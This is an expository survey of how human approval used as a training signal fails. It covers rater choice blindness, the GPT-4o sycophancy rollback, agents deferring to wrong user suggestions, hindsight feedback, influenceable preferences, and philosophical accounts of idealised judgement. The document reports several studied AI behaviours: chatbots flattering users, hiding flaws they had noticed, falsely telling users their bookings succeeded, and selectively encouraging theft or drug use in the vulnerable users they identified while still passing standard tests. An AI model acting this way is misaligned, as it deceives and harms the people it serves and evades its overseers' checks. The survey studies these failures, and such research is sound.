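### People who defend the answer they rejected

All of this assumes that an evaluator's choice reflects a preference they had. Psychologists have doubted this since experiments on *choice blindness*. People picked the more attractive of two faces, were given the other photograph by sleight of hand, and explained why they had chosen it. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same thing with the kind of rating task developers use for RLHF.

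Fifty people recruited online each compared twenty pairs of AI responses shown side by side. For each pair, they chose the better response and explained their choice on the next page. On four of the twenty trials, that page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and they could no longer see the other one. Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is linked to the planet Venus, then praised the swapped response, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

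The 9% probably understates how much people noticed. Some explanations fitted the original choice better than the text shown, and 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness. Nine people never objected to a swap but described the swapping in a questionnaire at the end. Wu argues that this makes no difference to training, because rating platforms record clicks and not suspicions. But the participants clicked before the swap, and ordinary platforms don't swap anything, so the experiment doesn't show that recorded choices are wrong. It is better evidence that people's explanations of their choices are unreliable, and that many people have only a weak sense of which of two passable answers they liked. Wu's participants also agreed with the existing labels in hh-rlhf only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

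Wu tested how much unstable choices could harm a reward model by training two small ones on hh-rlhf with some of the labels reversed at random. The average margin by which preferred responses outscored rejected ones fell by half when about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model, and 33% for the larger. Accuracy fell little at first, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed.

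The difference follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. If evaluators prefer one reply 75% of the time and a fifth of the labels are then reversed at random, the recorded share falls to 65%. The reply's lead shrinks from 1.10 points to 0.62, but it stays ahead. Random reversals thus weaken the reward without shifting it towards flattery. Reversals do more harm on close pairs. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the two responses were nearest in score, the smaller model's preference changed on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when the clearest cases were reversed.

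Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. With half the labels reversed, the data contain no information about quality, and an undamaged reward model scored the chosen responses no higher than random ones. The damaged model's own scores still rose as the number of responses to choose from increased, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

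None of these tests used the participants' own choices, so they don't measure how much choice blindness matters in real training. A click is evidence of what someone would pick in that layout at that moment, but for close pairs it is weak evidence of a lasting preference. If small cues can tip these choices, a hint of agreement might too. Unstable choices would then lean in a shared direction, which $B$ measures, but the study doesn't test this.

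AI judges that replace human raters can be sycophantic too. Wu told fifteen models, in a calm tone, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time. But when Wu stated a model's choice correctly and pressed it to switch, the typical model did so on 91.4% of pairs.

### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update the following Monday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI regarded this behaviour as a safety concern for people in poor mental health or prone to depend on the assistant.

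OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the clicks probably favoured agreeable answers.

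The update looked good on OpenAI's standard evaluations, though none of them tracked sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone. OpenAI released it anyway because of the evaluation and trial results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday, two days after the full release, OpenAI could see the sycophancy in early use and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The full rollback took about another 24 hours.

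The user trial was very unlikely to catch this fault, because it measured thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, the same sort of observed approval that the update had just added to training. If users overrate agreement in the feedback used for training, they overrate it in the trial too. The expert testers spent a long time with the model and compared it with a written standard of behaviour, so their judgements were more considered. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over concerns of this kind even when user trials look good.

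The episode is strong evidence that a sycophantic model can do well in tests based on approval, but weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with that signal removed. Users were rating replies to their own messages, which Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the most sycophancy, but several things changed at once, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of those ratings.

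### Agents that take bad advice

An agent that carries out a task can do more harm by agreeing than a chatbot can, because it acts on the user's mistake. It also has a better chance of catching the mistake, since it can open the files and run the tests. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the net effect in *XYEval*, a Google DeepMind study. They took six existing benchmarks and added to each task a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user, such as a guess that a bug was in a certain file. They worded the suggestion as an opinion and left the task and its correct solution unchanged.

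| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 67.4 → 36.0 | 67.9 → 61.7 | 76.5 → 58.0 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 88.8 → 65.8 | 89.2 → 79.2 | 89.1 → 68.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 77.2 → 68.8 | 90.0 → 75.5 | 80.5 → 64.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 46.8 → 41.5 | 45.5 → 41.6 | 45.4 → 38.2 |

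The table gives percentage scores before and after the bad suggestion. The largest relative drop was 46.7%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench. A general warning about misleading suggestions reduced that drop to 18.3%, and a warning that named the wrong suggestion reduced it to 3.3%. Across all five models and six benchmarks, only one score rose, by 2.4%.

These drops don't measure sycophancy alone. In ordinary work, a user's guess about where a bug is tends to be useful, and a sensible colleague would look there first. An agent can therefore fail because it reasonably followed a wrong suggestion and then ran out of ideas. The most common failure was accepting the suggestion as fact without checking it, which could come from a lack of effort as much as from sycophancy. The comparison between models is also slightly uneven. On Terminal-Bench, each Gemini model was given suggestions it had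 written itself, while Claude and GPT were given suggestions written by another model, and a model may be especially likely to accept its own wrong ideas.

The customer-service tasks give a clearer sign of deference, because Wu and colleagues could compare an agent's private reasoning with what it told the customer. The three Gemini models spotted the flaw in the customer's idea in about 92% of conversations on average, but in 23% to 34% of those cases they never told the customer. Their scores mostly fell further when the simulated customer kept insisting. In one conversation, after the agent correctly refused a refund, the customer asked "Are you calling me a liar?", and the agent gave up and transferred the call. Being better at detecting mistakes wouldn't have helped there, since the agent already knew the policy.

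### A comforting answer to a grieving user

In the cases so far, the user would be better off with a correction and would probably say so later, but this isn't always true. Suppose a man's mother has died of bowel cancer after months of symptoms that he had told her were probably due to her diet. A week after the funeral, he asks an assistant whether he could have saved her. The assistant replies that he acted on what he knew, that these symptoms are easy to mistake for something minor, and that he clearly loved her. He gives this reply a thumbs-up. A more complete reply would have added that people whose cancer is found early are much more likely to survive, but he would have given that reply a thumbs-down.

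Whether his preference is an error depends partly on what is in the comforting reply. If he had been told that an earlier diagnosis would have made no difference, he would stop believing it once he knew the facts. He might still be glad that someone said it that week, because he can reject a statement and still approve of the decision to say it. The reply in the example contains nothing false but leaves out a fact. He could learn that fact, accept it completely and still think that the first week was the wrong time to hear it.

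It also matters why a person likes a reply. The tenant liked the assistant's yes because she took it as information about her contract. If she learned that the assistant says yes to everyone, the yes would be worthless to her, so she liked it because of a mistake. Kind words can help the son even if he knows that the assistant is kind to everybody. But "you acted on what you knew" comforts him partly because he takes it as a judgment of what he did, and it would comfort him less if he found out that the assistant would have told a negligent son the same thing. On reflection, he would probably still want kindness but no longer want a judgment that didn't depend on the facts.

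He is also less likely to keep his preference on reflection if he has a decision to make. Bowel cancer can run in families, so he may need to ask a doctor about screening. A year later, he might still approve of a reply that spared him the survival figures, but he would be much less likely to approve of one that never led him to find out about his own risk.

A developer can't settle the matter by giving the user the missing information and asking whether he would rather not have had it, because by then he already has it. She could ask people in advance how they want an assistant to treat them, or ask the same people long afterwards. The assistant could also ask the user whether he wants to talk about the medical side now. That question hints that there is something to tell, but it leaves the choice with him.

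Standard measures of sycophancy handle this case badly. He writes that he might have saved her, so a comforting reply contradicts him while telling him what he wants to hear. A detector that looks for agreement could count that reply as a correction. Shapira and colleagues note that some researchers include emotional validation under sycophancy, but their own analysis covers only agreement with false beliefs. Penalising all validation would be a poor alternative if, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports, people often prefer it most where it is appropriate.

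Another son with the same loss might want the survival figures at once and resent an assistant that held them back, and he might still feel that way after years of thought. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality couldn't suit all of the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. If both sons send the same message, a reward model that is given only the message and the reply must score that reply the same for both.

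## Approval before and after the consequences are known

The tenant rated the assistant's advice before she acted on it, so she was partly rating a forecast. She expected the notice to work because the assistant had told her it would. Much advice about money, work or health is valuable only if it turns out well when someone follows it, but the advice itself shapes what that person expects to happen. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards a system for raising people's expectations. One remedy is *hindsight feedback*, in which evaluators give their ratings after seeing real or simulated consequences.

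### Buying a television on a chatbot's word

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this remedy in a simulated shop in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). A customer chooses between three products and has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has a table of every product's features, some marked as unspecified, and the customer has to ask it about them. Her true utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if her purchase fails the requirement. If it meets the requirement, her utility is the price of the cheapest product that does so divided by the price she paid.

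In one published example, televisions priced at $1,860 and $1,438 had 8K resolution, and the resolution of a third, at $1,010, was unspecified. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that the cheapest one had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the one at $1,438, which has a utility of 1, compared with 0.77 for the one at $1,860. A customer comparing the two conversations on the spot will probably prefer the first, because she thinks it saved her $428, but she will change her mind when she looks up the resolution.

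During training, a large language model played customers who consulted chatbots in two shops, decided what to buy, and chose which service they preferred. In the hindsight version, the model also simulated what the customer would find out after the purchase and used this when choosing the preferred service. A small chatbot trained on immediate feedback received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true utility was −0.71, so they would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight feedback, the rating was 0.41 and the utility 0.18. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in two other tasks, recommending restaurants and online courses. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

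The simulated consequences don't have to be very accurate for this to work. Utility was still 0.12 when the simulator was the small chatbot's own underlying model. The chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating, because what the customer finds out depends on which television she bought, not on what the chatbot led her to expect. Consistent errors in the simulation would still do harm. If the simulator wrongly showed cheap televisions as having 8K, training would favour recommending them.

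The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two finished chatbots. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
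| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers returning the product | 64% | 23% |

An ordinary satisfaction survey would have shown almost no difference between the chatbots, with the worse one slightly ahead. The study is good evidence that a short delay can reveal a large gap when the consequences are easy to check. It is less informative about harder decisions, because participants were shopping to meet a requirement that the researchers had assigned, and they learned the result within minutes.

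Hindsight also reveals only some mistakes. People who bought nothing got no new information, so they couldn't lower a chatbot's rating for discouraging them from buying a good product. In another published conversation, the chatbot trained with hindsight told a customer that only a $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, although a $770 one had them too. A customer who buys the $950 dishwasher and learns only that it has adjustable racks will be satisfied, because she won't find out about the cheaper one.

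### How long to wait

Liang and colleagues prove that as evaluators see a longer stretch of consequences, their choices approach those of an ideal evaluator who sees all of them. The proof puts a limit on how much the unseen part can matter. Suppose each step after the conversation brings a reward between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by $\gamma$, which is less than 1. If the evaluator sees $N$ steps, the rest can change the difference in value between two outcomes by at most

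$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$$

If rewards vary by at most one point and $\gamma$ is 0.9, this limit is 9 points when the evaluator sees no consequences, 1.1 points after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. But if she cares almost as much about the distant future as about tomorrow, with $\gamma$ at 0.99, the limit is about 60 points even after 50 steps. The theorem therefore gives only a weak guarantee for choices such as a career or a medical treatment, unless she waits a very long time.

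The theorem also assumes that evaluators see the consequences accurately, but running a simulator for longer won't reveal a side effect that it doesn't model. It assumes that evaluators choose between consequences according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with only random mistakes. Most importantly, it assumes that the person who judges the outcome still wants what she wanted when she asked for advice.

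### Asking users again two days later

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose collecting delayed judgements from people's everyday use of chatbots. Their browser extension, BITE, prompts users for a rating after a conversation on one of nine topics, such as travel or homework. It prompts them again when they open an email, such as a booking confirmation, that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation. The email is only a rough sign that the user has acted on the advice.

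Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the answer changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those (p = 0.045). One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer applied. Ratings also sometimes rose. Another participant rated an answer about a school project as more accurate and relevant after reading several papers.

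This is weak evidence about how often people change their minds. Only one of the five measures, trust, was statistically significant, and it would not be after a standard correction for testing five. The repeated questions may also have made participants more critical. Nobody has trained a model on these ratings, so the study can't show whether they would make a better training target than immediate ones.

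Gebreegziabher and colleagues also say that they can't separate better judgement from hindsight bias, people's tendency to think they could have foreseen whatever happened. A traveller might mark down sensible advice to take the train because that particular train broke down. Such bad luck averages out over many ratings, but rare disasters are harder to handle. Suppose an assistant advises 100 travellers to skip insurance. Ninety-nine save £40 each, and one loses £10,000. Together they are about £6,000 worse off, yet 99% would give the advice a thumbs-up after the trip.

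### When advice changes the person who rates it

A later rating can also be misleading because the system has changed what the person wants or believes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by giving a person a "cognitive state" that covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this state, and the person may then score the same action differently.

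In one example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them and scores the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one 100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, its total is zero after the second theory and positive from the third onwards. Asking Bob afterwards doesn't help, because by then he is glad it happened. The same scores could come from a reluctant pupil whose teacher pushes him until he loves mathematics. A developer therefore can't tell from scores alone whether a change was good for someone.

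In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took models that already had safety training and trained them further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from simulated users. In one setting, a user who is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asks the chatbot for advice, makes a decision and then continues the conversation. The researchers set up the simulation so that users who tried it enjoyed it and rated the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.

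Those users gave their ratings with some hindsight, after they had acted but before the harm appeared. Williams and colleagues admit that the setting is unrealistic, because not everyone would react this way. But they also found that a chatbot can learn harmful behaviour from a small minority of users. In a therapy setting, they made only 2% of users respond well to encouragement of things like theft or drug use. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else good advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

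The remedies they tried worked only in part. Mixing safety data into the training data, even as 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations was more effective but had a side effect in a travel-booking setting, where the booking tool returned errors that users couldn't see. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk them out of booking, which left them with no failed booking to complain about later. For example, it asked if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

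### How far AI systems can change people's minds

Those experiments used language models to play all the users, so they don't show how easily a chatbot could change a real person's views. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured this in nearly 19,000 conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first study, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

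The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI still led by 4.1 points after the debaters spent two four-hour sessions practising against it and studying what it would have said in their place. A later study found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

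The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

These results make it plausible that a system could change the opinions of the people who rate it. They don't show that training on approval produces such persuasion, because the researchers instructed the systems to persuade. The ratings also came straight after the conversation, so they provide little evidence of how long a changed opinion lasts. Some of the influence may also have been welcome, since people who change their minds after learning accurate facts have often improved their judgement.

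### One year, three verdicts

Suppose Sam moves to Leeds for a new job, knows nobody there and tells an assistant that he is lonely. The assistant can answer his questions and otherwise leave him alone, or it can keep him company with a long conversation every evening for a year. Sam can be in one of three states of mind when he judges the year of conversations, and he scores each month of it against 0 for being left alone:

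- Sam today thinks it would be a pleasant stopgap and gives it 1.
- Sam after a year of these conversations finds other people tiring and looks forward to the assistant all day. He gives it 8.
- Sam after a year without them has joined a climbing club and made friends. He thinks the conversations would have taken up the evenings when he met them, and gives it −5.

An immediate rating and a hindsight rating would both favour the conversations. The only Sam who would object is the one he would have become without them, and nobody can ask that Sam if the assistant goes ahead. The hindsight rating worked in the shop example because the customer learned a fact about her television and still wanted 8K, whereas Sam's later approval comes mostly from a change in what he wants.

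Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose scores should count. To apply them here, we assume that the assistant chooses once for the whole year and that Sam changes after three months whichever option it chooses. The table gives the total score for the year's conversations under each rule.

| Rule | Whose scores count | Total | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Sam as he is each month | 75 | Rewards making Sam easier to please |
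| Final | Sam at the end, for the whole year | 96 | Ignores any objection he had before he changed |
| Initial | Sam today, for the whole year | 12 | Holds him to views he might have good reason to revise |
| Natural shifts | Sam as he would have been each month without the assistant | −42 | Gives up on helping him change for the better |
| Constrained real-time | Sam each month, but only for plans that don't alter how he changes | Ruled out | May rule out almost everything useful |
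| Myopic | Sam now, for the next month only | 1 | Misses harm that builds up slowly |
| Privileged | One version of Sam that the developer picks | Depends on the version | Someone has to justify the choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of Sam, each with a veto | Ruled out | A single objection blocks a plan |

The initial rule can still lead a system to change people, although it looks like the safest way to prevent this because the system gains nothing by altering their later opinions. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate it. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there. Myopic systems can also do harm by influencing people. They may favor clickbait because it gets an immediate click, and the user's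 loss of trust comes too late to count.

The natural-shifts rule gives the most sensible answer in Sam's case, but only because things would have gone well without the assistant. If he would have started drinking heavily instead, the rule would judge the assistant by the standards of a heavy drinker. The rule also requires knowing what would have happened without the assistant. A developer could estimate this by randomly withholding the evening conversations from some lonely users and comparing the two groups a year later. That would show how such people usually turn out, but Sam might have turned out differently. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to say what "without the system" means in practice.

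Adding up monthly scores also leaves out what Sam thinks about the change itself. He might enjoy every conversation and still be horrified at the thought of becoming someone who avoids people. In this model, people score what the system does, with no direct way to score how it changes them.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each rule either permits influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be much use. They still think acceptable compromises are possible, since people manage to help friends whose preferences change without a theory of how to do it. The choice of rule hardly matters for a television, because the customer wants one that meets her requirement both before and after any change in her preferences. It matters a great deal for a companion, a therapist or a source of political news. A high rating a year later could then be a sign of success or of influence the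 person wouldn't have wanted.

The privileged rule could in principle always give the right answer if the developer picked the right version of Sam. That version might know how both years would have gone and have thought carefully about which he prefers. But Carroll and colleagues consider only states of mind that a person could reach, and Sam can't live through both years.

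## What judgement on reflection could mean

Philosophers described judges like this better-informed Sam long before anyone trained an AI system on ratings, and AI researchers have since described others. They disagree about what to improve in the judge, with some adding only facts and others adding time, a better character or better company. Two improved versions of the same person can therefore give different verdicts on the same output.

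### What an assistant could aim for

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six aims that are easy to confuse. Each could require something different in the tenancy case.

| Aim | The assistant does what... | In the tenancy case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the user tells it to do | Drafts a notice that quotes the clause |
| Expressed intentions | the user means by that | Drafts a notice that would actually end the tenancy |
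| Revealed preferences | the user's behaviour shows she prefers | Gives more of the quick, confident replies she clicks on |
| Informed preferences | the user would want if she were rational and informed | Helps her settle the rent and talk to her flatmate first |
| Interests | is best for the user, objectively speaking | Perhaps advises her to stay, if moving would put her in debt |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines this | Also considers the flatmate, who would lose a home |

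A thumbs-up is behaviour, so observed approval is a form of revealed preference. Gabriel sees no clear reason to give revealed preferences authority over what a system does. People choose things that harm them, and some want to restrict or hurt others. People who have had few opportunities may also want less because they are used to less, a point he takes from the economist Amartya Sen. Many goals could also explain the same choice. The tenant might have clicked because they wanted sound legal advice, a quick reply or reassurance.

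Idealised judgement is closest to informed preferences. Gabriel points out that informed people can still have bad aims. On David Hume's view, people use reason to find means to their ends but not to choose the ends, so a perfectly informed person could want to ruin a rival. Informed preferences can also conflict with interests. A climber who knows every risk might still attempt a mountain that an assistant devoted to her health would tell her to avoid. Some philosophers, including Immanuel Kant and Derek Parfit, hold that rationality also requires worthwhile ends, which would make it irrational to spend one's life counting blades of grass. Gabriel thinks people disagree too much about which ends are worthwhile for developers to rely on this.

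If moral truth exists, even outputs that people would endorse on reflection could be morally wrong. In practice, though, a system can follow only beliefs about value, and Gabriel notes that reasonable people's beliefs differ. He therefore wants developers to look for fair principles that people with different moral views could endorse, rather than the one true moral theory.

### An observer, an informed self and an adviser

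In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means that any *ideal observer* would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows every non-ethical fact and can imagine all of them vividly at once. He has no stake in the outcome and no special feelings for anyone involved, and his reactions are consistent. In other respects he is a normal human being.

Firth's observer does not start from any particular person's values. If he judged Sam's year of conversations, he would have no reason to care more about Sam than about the friends Sam might have made at the climbing club. This impartiality suits moral questions, which were Firth's subject, but makes the observer a poor guide to what Sam would want after thinking it over.

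In his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Richard Brandt called a person's desire rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*. In this process, the person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind the available relevant facts and sound logic, while nobody tells him what to value. Someone who fears all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose the fear as he learns to tell dangerous dogs from friendly ones.

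Velleman (1988) recounts in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that Brandt applied this test to a Harvard professor with a job offer in Los Angeles. The professor should ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after the therapy. If he wants to stay mainly because his father used to praise Harvard, and that attraction would fade once he examined it, Brandt would not count it as a reason to stay. The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes the therapy as essentially an attempt to change idiosyncratic associations from childhood. It objects that this separates healthy from unhealthy desires, when Brandt had set out to separate rational from irrational ones.

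Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), turned the informed self into an adviser. He starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, who is A with complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances and unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want, rather than what A+ wants for himself, if A+ found himself in A's actual situation.

The extra step matters because A+ and A have different needs. A+ already knows everything, so he doesn't want to learn anything. A tenant who copied the wants of her fully informed self would never pay for a lawyer, but that self would advise her to see one.

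Railton uses this adviser to say what is good for a person, so he joins two aims that Gabriel separates, informed preferences and interests. He thinks that facts about A's body, tastes and circumstances, rather than the advice itself, make something good for A. The same facts explain why A+ would give the advice. Railton also keeps a person's good apart from morality. He accepts that some people might need unappealing things to flourish, and he would rather criticise those things as immoral than deny that they are good for the person. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that the analysis can achieve all of its goals.

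### Fitting judgements and principles together

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a process of reflection that a real person could begin. She starts with the moral judgements she is confident in, leaving out any she made while frightened or upset, or when she stood to gain. Rawls uses the term "considered judgments" for these starting points, not for the result of reflection. She then looks for principles that would explain her judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever she trusts less, and she continues until they fit. Rawls calls the result *reflective equilibrium*.

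Suppose someone believes that an assistant must never withhold a medical fact, but also feels sure that the comforting reply to the grieving son was right. She could give up the principle, change her mind about the reply, or narrow the principle, perhaps to facts that bear on a decision the son has to make now. If she narrowed it, she would then test it on other cases, such as his need for screening, and might have to revise it again.

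In a more demanding version, *wide* reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival moral theories and the arguments for them. Even then, Rawls mainly idealises how well her views fit together and how fairly she has tested them. She still does the judging herself, without knowing everything.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted an aim for a superintelligent AI system, meaning one far more capable than any human. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's *decision* and box B his *volition*, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. The tenant's thumbs-up was a decision in this sense.

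Most cases are harder than choosing a box, so Yudkowsky describes a person's volition as what the person would wish for under four conditions:

- *Knew more.* Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- *Thought faster.* Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks thinks for another week and finds a simpler way that he prefers.
- *Were more the people we wished we were.* Fred wants to kill Steve and says that this would protect others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's volition.
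- *Had grown up farther together.* The calculation includes how people would influence one another, because nobody develops their values alone in a padded cell.

Firth also gave his judge an ideal character, but the same one for every question and person. Yudkowsky uses the character each person wishes to have. He then combines the volitions of everyone alive and has the system act where they strongly agree.

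Three measures limit how far the system should trust these calculations. *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's volition is, and *muddle* is how much it contradicts itself. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. Yudkowsky wanted high values on any of them to weaken a demand for action more than a warning against it. If people's distant future selves prized cheesecake for reasons nobody alive could understand, the system shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it might stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

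By the time he finished the essay, Yudkowsky doubted whether these weighting rules belonged in the starting design. He meant the whole proposal as a first step that people's combined volition could replace with something better. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends the aim only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align a system with a complicated target.

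### HCH on one question

In Christiano's model, the judge is one ordinary person with a limited amount of time and a machine that answers questions. The machine answers each question exactly as she would if she had the same amount of time and the same machine. She gets no new facts and no better character. Christiano named the model *HCH* in January 2016, for "Humans Consulting HCH", after Yudkowsky suggested a recursive acronym.

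Suppose the person is the tenant and everyone has ten minutes to decide whether she can end her contract early. She has all forty pages but can't read them in that time.

1. She finds the clause about giving notice and asks the machine whether anything else in the contract limits it.
2. The machine's answer is what she would say to that question, so we can picture a copy of her receiving it, with the contract attached. The copy also has only ten minutes. She asks the machine forty questions, one about each page.
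3. Forty more copies each read a single page. They can answer directly, so they delegate nothing. Thirty-eight find no limit. One finds the condition about unpaid rent, and one finds that two tenants signed jointly.
4. The copy who asked about the pages combines their answers. She reports that the notice works only if all the rent due has been paid, and that the other tenant may have to agree.
5. The tenant knows that she has withheld rent and that her flatmate wants to stay. She concludes that she can't leave early as things stand.

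This took the tenant and 41 copies. Each had at most ten minutes, so together they had up to seven hours. A tree with more levels could handle much larger questions. The copies exist only in the definition, which specifies what answer to look for but not how to build a system that finds it.

Christiano had set out the mathematics in an earlier essay, Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, which gives the person a few days for each question. Let $J$ be any function that answers questions, and let $R^J(Q)$ be the person's answer to question $Q$ when she can consult $J$ as often as she likes. Then $J$ represents her judgement if, for every question,

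$$J(Q) = R^J(Q)$$

Consulting $J$ and thinking further would then leave all of its answers unchanged. Christiano calls this a reflective equilibrium too. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such $J$ exists if answers can be random, though there may be several, and some may be bad. The essay calls the result "considered judgment". However, it counts as idealised judgement in the sense used here, because nobody could supply all those perfect copies.

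### The human at the base of HCH

HCH depends heavily on how the person at its base uses her help. If every copy passed her question on unchanged, the tree would go on forever and no copy would do any work. Each copy has to recognise when she can answer directly and otherwise break the question into easier ones. She also has to notice when the answers she receives don't make sense.

Christiano illustrates this with chess. To find out whether White can force a win, a person can ask copies of themselves about the position after each possible move. Each copy does the same for the next player's moves, until the copies reach finished games and can read off the results. An adult who handled draws carefully could play perfect chess this way. A four-year-old with the same help would play terribly, because it wouldn't occur to her to ask how to approach the question. Christiano thinks there is a good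 chance that adults, unlike small children, are above a threshold of capability that lets them work out almost anything with this process. He accepts that if there is no such threshold, adults could fail just as the child does.

Missing facts are another limit. Every copy of the tenant starts with what she knows, and she may not know whether both joint tenants must agree to the notice. Adding more copies won't help unless they can look things up, in which case one of them could find a housing charity's guide. Christiano gives the example of the exact weight of Mars, which nobody can work out by thinking. He doesn't regard this as a serious problem for a machine that asks what it should do, because the right answer may be to run an experiment.

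The person also has to resist bad arguments. A copy who searches a huge number of arguments and passes the most convincing one up is running best-of-N on her own judgement, with the risks that brings. Christiano suggests precautions, such as asking whether reading an answer would lead her into a mistake. These work only if her checks remove errors faster than they add new ones. He is optimistic that careful people could manage this, but offers no experiment to support it.

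Despite these problems, Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely. Other definitions have gaps that are hard to fill. If a developer asks what the tenant would think after ten thousand years, someone has to decide who she talks to and what keeps her sane. HCH needs only an actual person, a fixed amount of time and a rule for answering her questions. A developer can also approximate HCH one step at a time by giving a real person a question, letting her consult an imperfect version of the machine and recording her answer. Later training proposals build on this procedure.

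The table compares HCH with the other accounts.

| Account | What is idealised | Starting point | Judges as the person or for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firth's ideal observer | Facts, imagination, impartiality, consistency | Nobody in particular | Neither: judges acts from outside |
| Brandt's surviving desires | Facts and logic, brought vividly to mind | The person's desires | As the person |
| Railton's adviser | Facts, imagination, reasoning about means | The person's desires and circumstances | For the person as she is |
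| Rawls's reflective equilibrium | Fit between judgements and principles, fair conditions | The person's moral judgements | As the person |
| Coherent Extrapolated Volition | Facts, thinking, character, social setting | Everyone now alive | For everyone now alive |
| HCH | Time and help | One person as she is now | For the person, through copies of her |

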